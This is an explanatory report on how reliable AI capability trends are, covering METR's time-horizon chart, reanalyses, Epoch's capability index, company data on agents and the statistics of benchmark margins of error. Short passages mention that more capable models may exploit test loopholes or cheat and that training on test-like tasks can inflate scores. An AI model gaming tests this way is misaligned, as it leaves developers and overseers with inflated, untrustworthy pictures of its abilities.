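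*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the trend depends on METR's figures for how long each task takes a person. METR treats these times as exact, although each may come from one or two people or from an estimate. The reanalysis allowed for this uncertainty, and also tried counting people's failed attempts as evidence that a task takes longer than METR assumed.

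The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a seven-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 equals about eight months of progress. The analysis comes from a blog post, and AI wrote almost all of its code, though the author has published the code for others to check. It also uses METR's tasks, so it can't show whether the trend holds for other work.

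Chance adds more uncertainty. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. To calculate such a range, METR's software repeatedly draws random samples of the tasks and attempts, fits a new curve to each sample, and records how much the horizon varies. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

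The range became even wider for Claude Opus 4.6, because it solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that it couldn't do. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. At a seven-month doubling time, the two ends of that range are about two years of progress apart. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy."

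Some of this error cancels when METR compares models. An unusually easy set of tasks lengthens every model's horizon, so the difference between two models is somewhat more certain than either figure, though still not certain enough to rank close competitors. Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Lee likewise concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. The case for trusting a trend is therefore strongest across many models and several years, and much weaker from one model to the next.

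### Similar growth from very different starting points

If the height of the line depends on the kind of task but the slope doesn't, different kinds of work should produce roughly parallel lines. METR applied its method to other fields and found similar exponential trends with different horizons. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, but those for visual computer use, where a model operates programs by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. One reason is that models were poor at perceiving what was on the screen. If horizons in both fields double every seven months, visual computer use is three to four years behind software.

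A firm that used a software time horizon to judge whether a model could operate its accounting program on screen could be wrong by a factor of 100, even if METR had measured the software horizon perfectly. The gap may be even larger for physical work. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working or whether a resource is limited. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. The 80% horizons likewise grew at about the same rate as the 50% horizons, though they were only a fifth as long.

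These comparisons could have detected only large differences. Even the messier tasks were ones a program could grade, and Kwa and colleagues don't rule out meaningfully slower progress on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* calculates horizons from a different benchmark, for models released between June 2023 and February 2026, and finds that a single curve fits them well. Its human standard is a median AI researcher working without AI, whereas METR let people use language models on some of its tasks. According to the analysis, such choices should shift the horizons more than the doubling time. By its own account, the analysis has no ground truth, so it is weaker evidence than METR's, which comes largely from timing people on the tasks.

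### A scale with no fixed zero

Timing people on every task is slow and expensive. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* measures change without timing people, by combining many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method.

A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, and so would much better models, while recent models would all get nearly full marks on an old test such as WinoGrande. Benchmarks of intermediate difficulty connect the two ends, because some models have taken both an easy test and a harder one. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

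score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

The number α describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4o's capability at 1.77 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope (α) 3, GPT-4o would score 33% and GPT-5 would score 88%. On a harder one with difficulty 3 and the same slope, they would score 2% and 26%. If a new model is tested only on the harder benchmark and scores 26%, its capability must be about 2.65, and it can be compared with models tested only on the easier one. The researchers fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

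Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores, because they depend only on the difference between capability C and difficulty D. The researchers therefore had to choose a zero point, and they used the difficulty of WinoGrande. A capability of 2.65 means nothing by itself, but the gap between two models' capabilities predicts how differently they will score.

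The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To make the scale easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues matched it to METR's horizons and found that capability explained 85% of the variation in their logarithms:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

An increase of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, which means a doubling time of roughly four months. (The paper gives five months in one place and four in another.) Because the index uses many benchmarks besides METR's tasks, it provides additional evidence that models have been improving fast. But it provides no additional evidence for the horizons themselves, because the hours and minutes used in the conversion come from METR.

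A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Some of the scores come from outside sources that didn't use the same harness for every model, so a difference between two models' scores may be partly due to setup.

Even if a scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, researchers can use it to look for a change of pace, because the ratio of two slopes depends on neither. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had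 found most informative.

### METR's November 2026 update

A trend's reliability depends on the tasks used to measure its latest points. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The models' estimated horizons changed, which METR attributed mainly to the new tasks and to chance. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with the larger collection.

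On November 20, 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on skills that matter for AI research and development, and concluded that these skills are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and that some capabilities have continued to improve exponentially. The summary gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier chart. The 2025 paper gave seven months, but had already suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024.

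The update also included tasks that require judgement and that no program can grade. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models still showed signs of progress in designing tests. Newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while those from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This rating and the finding that no design was useful can both be true only if METR set the bar lower than usefulness.

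Such grades show the direction of change but not its speed. To calculate a doubling time, METR needs to know how far apart two results are, and nobody can say how many doublings lie between "clearly below" and "borderline above". Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The best-measured trends therefore come from work that a program can check, which is also the work that developers can most easily train models to do.

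### Decisions that need a level

Knowing the doubling time doesn't help a firm decide whether to give a model its two-hour tasks today. If the model's horizon on that work is 120 minutes, it will succeed half the time. If METR's figure is ten times too high for that work, the doubling time is the same, but the true horizon is 12 minutes, and with the same β of 0.6 the model will succeed about 12% of the time.

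The firm may also need a success rate far above 50%. Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. On the curve with the 120-minute horizon, success reaches 98% only for tasks of about 80 seconds or less, and that figure assumes the curve keeps its shape where METR has little data. Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths to measure 99% reliability directly.

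Google and OpenAI have published success rates for their own staff's tasks. Naam estimates from this data that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools. The usual estimates, which convert Epoch's index into METR horizons, are 41 and 33 times as long. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, in which case the trend would be wrong as well as the level.

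Part of the gap comes from METR's use of times from generally skilled programmers, since an expert in a field may work up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would reduce the gap at OpenAI from a factor of 33 to about 3. Maintainers also found lower quality in code that passes tests, which could account for some of the rest.

A tenfold error matters much less to a government preparing for AI systems that can do month-long projects than to a company that has promised stronger security once its models can do four-hour tasks. At a seven-month doubling time, the error moves the government's forecast from 2030 to about 2032, and the government has reason to start preparing in either case. The company has to know whether its models can already do four-hour tasks.

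OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. On these figures, a manager at OpenAI could let an agent monitor a training run but should expect people to do most of the work on the code that runs finished models.

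## When is the trend itself wrong?

A trend is still correct if every model's result is too high by the same factor. If that factor grows from one model to the next, progress looks faster than it is. Suppose the true time horizon h doubles every T_h months, and the tests overstate it by a factor c that doubles every T_c months. The measured horizon is H = c × h. Each month, log2 h rises by 1 / T_h and log2 c rises by 1 / T_c, so the growth rates add:

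1 / T_H = 1 / T_h + 1 / T_c

If the true horizon doubles every 7 months and the overstatement doubles every 9.3 months, the measured doubling time, T_H, is 4 months. Over 28 months, the true horizon doubles four times and the overstatement three times, so the chart shows seven doublings. Models can then do tasks 16 times as long as before, but they seem to do tasks 128 times as long. The points still lie on a straight line, so nobody can detect the problem by looking at the chart.

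The trend itself could be wrong if training increasingly resembles the tests. METR's tasks mostly have exact instructions and automatic grading, like the tasks developers use for reinforcement learning. If each new model gets more practice on such tasks than the last, results on METR's tasks will improve faster than results on other work. Cheating could have the same effect, because a more capable model may find loopholes that testers miss.

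The overstatement may also grow once and then stop. If a change in training doubles the overstatement partway through a 14-month period, a true doubling time of 7 months looks like 4.7 months over that period. Afterwards the measured doubling time returns to 7 months, which people may mistake for a slowdown. The overstatement can also shrink, for example if developers start training models to write code that maintainers like. If it halves every 28 months, a true doubling time of 7 months looks like 9.3 months.

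### Do acceptance rates rise as fast as test scores?

METR's study of project maintainers checks this directly, because it compares automated test results with human decisions on the same code. Across five models from mid-2024 to September 2025, the acceptance rate, adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. METR's results with and without the adjustment imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by about 18.

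| Data | How much faster test scores rose (points a year) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five, without the adjustment | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Record-setting models only | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest | 23.7 | 10.5 |

With a standard error of 5.5, the 95% range for the main result runs from about −1 to 20 points a year, so acceptance may have kept pace with the tests or fallen far behind. The real uncertainty is larger, because METR's calculation treats the choice of models and the 68% baseline as fixed.

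The result also depends heavily on GPT-5, which nearly matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the tests, but maintainers judged its code much worse. GPT-5 did not set a record on this benchmark, and without it the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a range from about −20 to 28. In scikit-learn, the only project with two maintainers, acceptance even rose faster than test scores, though this could be chance.

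METR's time horizons for the same models give a rough estimate of the overstatement c. The ratio of the horizon measured by tests to the horizon measured by maintainers is 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 9 for Claude Opus 4, 20 for GPT-5 and 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. From the first model to the last, c roughly tripled in 15 months, so it doubled about every nine months, much as in the example above. But it hardly grew between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's 95% range for the doubling time measured by tests runs from 158 months shorter than the doubling time measured by maintainers to 2 months longer, which METR calls too wide to take seriously.

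A reanalysis posted online went further and concluded that models had not improved at programming for over a year. Its author tested three curves by leaving out one model at a time, fitting each curve to the acceptance rates of the other four, and checking how well it predicted the missing one. The average squared error was 0.0129 for a gently rising line, 0.0117 for a single step up around the end of 2024, and 0.0100 for a constant rate. The rising line typically missed by about 11 percentage points and the constant by 10.

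With only five models, this method can favour a constant even when there is real progress, because a line that predicts the oldest or newest model from the other four magnifies any errors in their rates. If the models are evenly spaced in time and their errors are independent, the line will predict better on average only when the real rise from first to last is more than about 1.7 times the typical error in one model's rate. With a typical error of 10 points, acceptance could rise by up to about 17 points over the period and the constant would still tend to predict better.

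Other readers objected that the sample mixes models of different sizes and ends before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which they considered clearly better. The reanalysis had already noted that people said this about new models throughout 2025. Five models are enough to show that the tests overstated the level of performance, but not whether acceptance was flat, rising slowly or keeping pace with test scores.

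### Real work at OpenAI and Google

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses later data, from OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work, to argue that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. He writes that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew dramatically more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts imply. One of these forecasts is AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems rapidly take over AI research.

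The other forecast extends METR's chart using Epoch's index of capabilities. It assumes that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five-point rise in the index. Epoch has estimated that the index rises 14 points a year, so the horizon would double about every 4.3 months. Naam is therefore comparing OpenAI's data with a conversion from other benchmarks, and any error in the five-point rule would also look like a growing gap.

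Naam attributes this to benchmark designers favouring clear-cut tasks that a program can grade, while real work is messier. He acknowledges that METR and AI 2027 expected benchmark times and real times to differ, perhaps by a factor of ten. That answers part of his complaint about the level of these times, but not his claim about their growth.

For its September report, OpenAI grouped the tasks its researchers gave to agents by the estimated time a person would need. An AI classifier then judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. In November OpenAI published a longer series with an updated method, so the two sets of figures don't form a single trend.

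METR gives each model the same set of tasks, but OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give their agents, and those choices change over time. Suppose they handed over only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs (79% success) and writing the code that runs finished models (25%). If monitoring grew from 20% to 50% of the work, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such changes may explain part of the rise in its figures.

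The choice of tasks could also hide progress. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level work over time. If the tasks within each length group are also getting harder, the success rates understate how much the agents have improved.

Naam says Google's data covers only one period, so it can't settle the question. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, reports that AI research as a whole had not accelerated significantly and that people remained involved even though AI had automated some parts. The claim of a growing gap therefore rests on OpenAI's data.

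A rough check is possible with OpenAI's November figures for March and October (23% and 46% on tasks of two to four hours, 13% and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours). Placing the two groups at 2.8 and 5.7 hours (their geometric midpoints) and fitting METR's success curve to them gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
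| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew nearly as fast as METR's recent trend, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. If the benchmark horizon doubles every 4 months, the formula for adding growth rates implies that the overstatement doubles every 20 months at 50% success but every 5 months at 80%. Naam's conclusion therefore depends heavily on his choice of 80%. That choice makes sense for a firm that wants to leave agents unattended, but slow growth at 80% doesn't show that agents are improving slowly in general.

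The 80% figures in the table are also very uncertain, because they come from extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of about 15 minutes. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 34% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 20 minutes and its doubling time about 10 months. Naam's estimate for OpenAI is also 16 minutes, but he adjusts for unclear tasks and faulty tools, so the match is partly a coincidence.

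OpenAI's broader measure, an internal version of Epoch's index, doesn't show a slowdown. It has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). This is evidence that models' benchmark results are still improving quickly, but it doesn't refute Naam's claim that they are improving faster than performance on real work.

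### Where should the trend line start?

Even with perfect measurements, a doubling time depends on which models the analyst includes. METR's January 2026 table gives three doubling times for different starting years. The last column shows how long the horizon would take to grow from five hours, roughly that of the best model at the time, to 167 hours, a working month.

| Models released since | Doubling time | From 5 hours to a working month |
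|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 33 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 22 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 15 months |

Starting the trend line in 2019 gives a longer record, but it averages over years in which companies trained their models in very different ways. Starting it in 2024 describes recent progress better if growth really sped up then, but the estimate comes from fewer models, so it is more sensitive to chance. An analyst who tries several starting dates and publishes the fastest trend is also picking the best of many results.

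Growing overstatement could explain part of the apparent acceleration. If true horizons had kept doubling every 196 days while measured ones doubled every 89 days, the overstatement would have doubled every 163 days. It was a factor of 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in METR's maintainer study, so it would have reached about 14 after 15 months. The study's estimates for the two newest models were 20 and 6, which don't rule this out. But over two years the overstatement would have grown 22-fold, which is a lot to attribute to training for the test.

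Analysts can also fit a trend line whose slope can change. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which applied the method to other benchmarks, did this using only models that had set a new record. But keeping only record-setters favours lucky measurements. If the luck is always about the same size, it raises the line without making it steeper. However, METR's error ranges have grown as models have run out of hard tasks, so luck may now raise the newest records more than the old ones.

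### Four curves through the same points

Models' past results leave open whether the doubling time is constant. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed METR's data with a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each task as well as the ability of each model. It compared four shapes of growth, which fitted the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts for when the 50% horizon will reach a month or 125 years of human work:

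| Shape of growth | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Accelerating (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The dates are averages, each with wide uncertainty. Assuming a constant doubling time, the 95% range for a one-month horizon runs from March 2028 to May 2029, and the doubling time was 4.3 months, close to METR's own figure. The reanalysis therefore supports METR's description of recent growth, but not the assumption that growth will continue in the same way.

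In the comments on the post, someone from METR objected that the analysis left out the earliest models, and suggested that with data back to GPT-2, the best fits would probably be steady exponential growth or slightly faster growth. The author then added the older models and reported that the curves still fitted about equally well. The older data contain a bend that none of the four smooth curves describes well.

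The reanalysis also put 80% horizons about ten times lower than METR's, because it allowed for some tasks being much harder than others of the same length. That adjustment delays its forecast of a one-month horizon at 80% success by 11 to 20 months, depending on the shape of growth. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar model of their own gave 80% horizons about twice as high as METR's.

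### METR's March 2026 correction

In March 2026, METR corrected an error that had made its trend rise slightly too fast. When its software fitted a success curve to each model's results, it also penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve somewhat too shallow. This raised the 50% horizon for strong models and tended to lower it for weak ones. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

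A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling. If it applied only to the last model in a two-year trend with an 89-day doubling time, a line from the first model to the last would have a doubling time of about 93 days. The correction therefore affects the trend much less than the choice of starting date does.

METR then tried other reasonable ways of analysing its data. Most of them reduced the newest models' 50% horizons. They had the largest effect on Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the time by this measure:

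| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12 hours |
| Treating all tasks under 15 minutes as successes | 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Using private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Using private tasks only and adjusting for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Extra successes on short tasks reduce the 50% horizon because of how METR's curve is fitted. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which makes it reach 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls and the 80% horizon almost doubles.

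Errors in estimated task lengths matter more as models approach the longest tasks. METR estimates that 80% of individual people's times are within a factor of three of a task's true length. The tasks that look longest therefore likely include many whose length METR has overestimated, so a model that solves them gets too much credit. METR found that this had little effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5. The overstatement therefore grows over time, though METR is very unsure of its size.

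The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from five public tasks in AI research. Opus 4.6 always solved three of them and solved a fourth 86% of the time, while Opus 4.5 solved those four at most half the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR suspects the result mainly illustrates how much a few tasks can matter.

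The recent trend remains even with the lowest figure in the table. If a two-year trend that doubles every 89 days ended at 5 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours, a line from the first model to the last would double about every 104 days. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these analysis choices.

METR was already short of hard tasks in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* points out that leading models that year had time horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Because METR had published the tasks' topics, a developer could have trained for them, possibly without meaning to. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* adds that a shortage of tasks can also hide progress. Claude Opus 4.6 could have been a year ahead of METR's trend line, and the tests could not have confirmed it. A few months later, METR's estimates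 of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to over 270.

### Nathan Witkin's critique

Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. His first objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, which METR acknowledges. They don't involve working with others, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the settings mostly don't change. No model in the 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks this should have been the main result.

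METR found that models improved at a similar pace on messy and clean tasks. This is reasonable evidence that the trend holds across METR's own tasks, but weak evidence that it holds for work that a program can't grade.

Witkin also suspects that models had seen some answers. He matched 35 groups of tasks in the benchmark to an earlier METR document and found that 11 had public solutions and the tasks in another 10 were public. METR's March analysis is somewhat reassuring, because excluding the tasks METR counts as public changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%. But METR counts only about 15% of its enlarged collection as public, far less than Witkin's figures suggest, so its check may have missed some leaked answers.

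Witkin's most serious objection concerns the people whose times define the length of each task. METR recruited them mainly through its staff's professional contacts, and Witkin estimates that each task had about three successful attempts. METR paid these recruits $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly, although it also offered bonuses for finishing quickly.

If slow work made every task look twice as long, the doubling time would still be correct. It would be wrong if slow work inflated the times for long tasks by a larger factor than those for short ones. Suppose that the recorded time grows by a factor of 2.2 each time a task's true length doubles. A true doubling time of 7 months would then appear to be 6.2 months, a fairly small error in the trend. The error in the level would be serious, because over ten doublings, from a one-minute task to one of 17 hours, the recorded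 time would become 2.6 times too long.

One reply to Witkin in Transformer, which also ran his article, is that the chart clearly carries some information, so the right question is how much to learn from it. On this view, critics should write down exactly where they expect the trend to hold and where they expect it to fail. Naam's comparison comes closer to this than Witkin's article does, because later data from companies can confirm or contradict a growing gap.

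### Why steady progress can look like a jump or a stall

Many people judge progress from percentage scores, which can mislead even when every score is accurate. Suppose a model's odds of success, the number of successes per failure, grow by the same factor of 2.7 every year:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

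The score rises by 3 points in the first year, 23 points a year in the middle and 3 again in the last year. Someone who sees only years 2 to 5 may report a sudden breakthrough, and someone who sees only years 7 to 9 may report that progress has stalled. But over those last years failures fall from 12% to 2%, which could matter more to a user than the score's jump from 27% to 50%.

The jump is sharper on tasks with many steps. If a task has ten independent steps that must all succeed, an 80% success rate per step gives 11% for the whole task, 90% gives 35%, and 95% gives 60%. Faulty tasks that reject correct work can cause an earlier stall, because scores earned without cheating level off well below 100%.

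For this reason, METR and Epoch convert scores to scales on which equal steps in ability have equal size. The conversion can't recover information that the test didn't collect, such as how far beyond the benchmark's range a model is when it scores 0% or 100%. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* recommends caution about using scores from a collection of tasks as a ruler, even when the tasks were chosen with unusual care.

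The percentage scale also affects the comparison between tests and maintainers. The five models passed the tests on 58% of the tasks on average, and their adjusted acceptance rate averaged 33%. The same improvement in the odds would add 28 points a year at 58% but only about 25 at 33%. So about 3 of the 9.6 points in METR's result could appear even if the models improved equally fast by both standards. The remaining 7 points are little more than one standard error, so they are weak evidence that the tests overstated performance more over time.

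## How should a capability claim be reported?

Readers can allow for many of the errors in a score or a trend, but only if the people who publish it explain how they got it. A company that claims "our agent completes 70% of software tasks" hasn't told anyone which tasks it used, how many attempts the agent made, what they cost or who judged the results. Each missing detail invites a different wrong conclusion:

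| What to state | Wrong conclusion if it is missing |
|---|---|
| How the testers chose the tasks | The score applies to all work of that kind |
| All attempts, including failures | The published result is typical |
| Harness, settings and budget | Any user will get this result at the normal price |
| Human help | The agent can do the job unattended |
| Who graded the work, and by what standard | Work that passes is ready to use |
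| Margin of error | A small lead over another model is real |
| Whether rivals had the same setup | The model with the higher score is better |

Evaluators should decide what ability they want to measure before they see any results. Otherwise they can decide afterwards that only the tasks their model did well on count. NAAIMES calls it best practice to preregister a test, which means writing down the plan and getting it approved before testing starts. It also recommends that evaluators record every setting they tried and why they dropped the ones they didn't use. With that record, a reader can tell whether a score of 70% came from the only setting tried or from the best of thirty.

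A model's name doesn't fully identify what the testers ran. NAAIMES warns that different providers may offer the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one limits how much text the model can take in. Testers also sometimes switch off a model's safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do.

If a language model graded the work, the testers should report how well its grades matched human grades on a sample of the work. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index accepted two to three times as many of the newer models' projects as people did, a gap that only a comparison with human grades could reveal.

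NAAIMES advises evaluators to grade all models by the same rules, but lets them vary the prompts and settings when measuring the best each model can do. A setup that suits one model can hold another back, as the Standard harness did with Astra on ARC-AGI-3. When prompts or settings differ, readers need to know how much work went into tuning them for each model.

### How large is the margin of error?

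Suppose an agent makes one attempt at each of 200 tasks and succeeds at 140. Its score is 70%, but another 200 tasks of the same kind would give a slightly different score. If the tasks are independent, the typical size of this error is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a score p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 70% on 200 tasks, that is 3.2 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 6 points, so it runs from 64% to 76%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true success rate about 19 times out of 20. To halve the margin, the testers would need four times as many tasks.

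Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, DualChem, has 600 questions. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the best models answer about 67% of them correctly. The margin of error on that score is about 4 points if the questions are independent.

Repeating the same tasks reduces the margin less than adding new ones. Suppose the agent makes five attempts at each of the 200 tasks, with these results:

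| Successes out of 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 26 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 30 | 96 |

The agent succeeds in 700 of 1,000 attempts, so its score is still 70%. The four extra attempts per task reduce the margin from 6.4 points to 5.1. Even endless repetition would reduce it only to about 4.7, because these 200 tasks may be easier or harder than others of their kind. If the agent had made one attempt at each of 1,000 different tasks, the margin would be 2.8 points, but the testers wouldn't have learned that it solved 96 of the 200 tasks in all five attempts.

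The margin is wider if the tasks come in related groups. Suppose the 200 tasks come from 20 software projects, with ten from each. An agent that copes well with one project's code will probably do well on most of its ten tasks. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the variance (the square of the standard error) by

1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of tasks in each group, and r is the correlation between results in the same group. If r is 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times as large and the margin grows from 5.1 points to 8.5. If r were 1, all ten tasks in a project would succeed or fail together, so the 200 tasks would provide no more information than 20. With one attempt at each, the margin would be 20 points. SWE-bench Verified has groups of this kind, since nearly half of its tasks come from one project.

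NIST's report AI 800-3 uses generalised linear mixed models, a more flexible method that can account for differences in question difficulty. It applies them to data from 22 leading models on three benchmarks to illustrate how they can measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

Testers also lose precision when they set tasks aside for tuning. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests tuning on 70% to 80% of a benchmark's tasks and using the other 20% to 30% for the final score. With 200 tasks, that leaves 40 to 60 for the score, and a score of 70% on 50 independent tasks has a margin of error of 13 points. NAAIMES adds that the number of tuning tasks is usually what matters, not the percentage. For a small benchmark, it may be better to find tuning tasks elsewhere.

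These margins account only for random variation. If a tenth of the successes came from leaked answers, adding more tasks with leaked answers would narrow the margin but leave the score inflated.

### Rewriting the 70% claim

Using the results in the last example, the company could replace "our agent completes 70% of software tasks" with this (all the details are invented):

> Our agent fixed 70% of the bugs in our test (95% interval: 62% to 78%). We chose ten bugs at random from each of 20 open-source projects. Users reported them after the model's training data ended, and fixing each one took a programmer between 15 minutes and four hours. The agent ran in our public coding tool with default settings, without internet access or human help. It made five attempts at each bug, at an average cost of $1.80 and with a limit of $5. We counted an attempt as a success if it passed the project's tests.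 The agent fixed 48% of the bugs in all five attempts and 13% in none. The projects' maintainers reviewed 100 of the repairs that passed, without knowing who had written them, and accepted 62. They accepted 80 of 100 repairs by human programmers. Our previous model fixed 61% of the same bugs with the same tool, settings and limits. The new model's lead is 9 points (95% interval: 4 to 14).

The company has dropped the phrase "software tasks" because repairing reported bugs is weak evidence that the agent can design a new program. The company could also truthfully have advertised a higher number, such as the 87% of bugs that the agent fixed at least once in five attempts. The 48% that it fixed in all five attempts (pass^5) is more relevant to a firm that wants to leave the agent unattended. If the maintainers' sample is typical, about 43% of all attempts produce a repair they would accept.

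A buyer can also calculate the cost per successful repair. At $1.80 per attempt, a repair that passes the tests costs about $2.60 and one that the maintainers would accept costs about $4.10, not counting the time people spend finding the acceptable ones.

The two models' intervals overlap, since the old model's would run from about 53% to 69%. The lead is still clear because both models attempted the same bugs, so an unusually easy set would have raised both scores. To calculate the lead's margin of error, the company finds the new model's lead in each project and measures how much it varies across projects. If the 20 leads have a standard deviation of 11 points, the margin of error on their average is about 5 points.

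### What do benchmark papers report?

Many published benchmarks come with much less information. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They came from a pool of 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed the pool to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, narrowed it to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected the final 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

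| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

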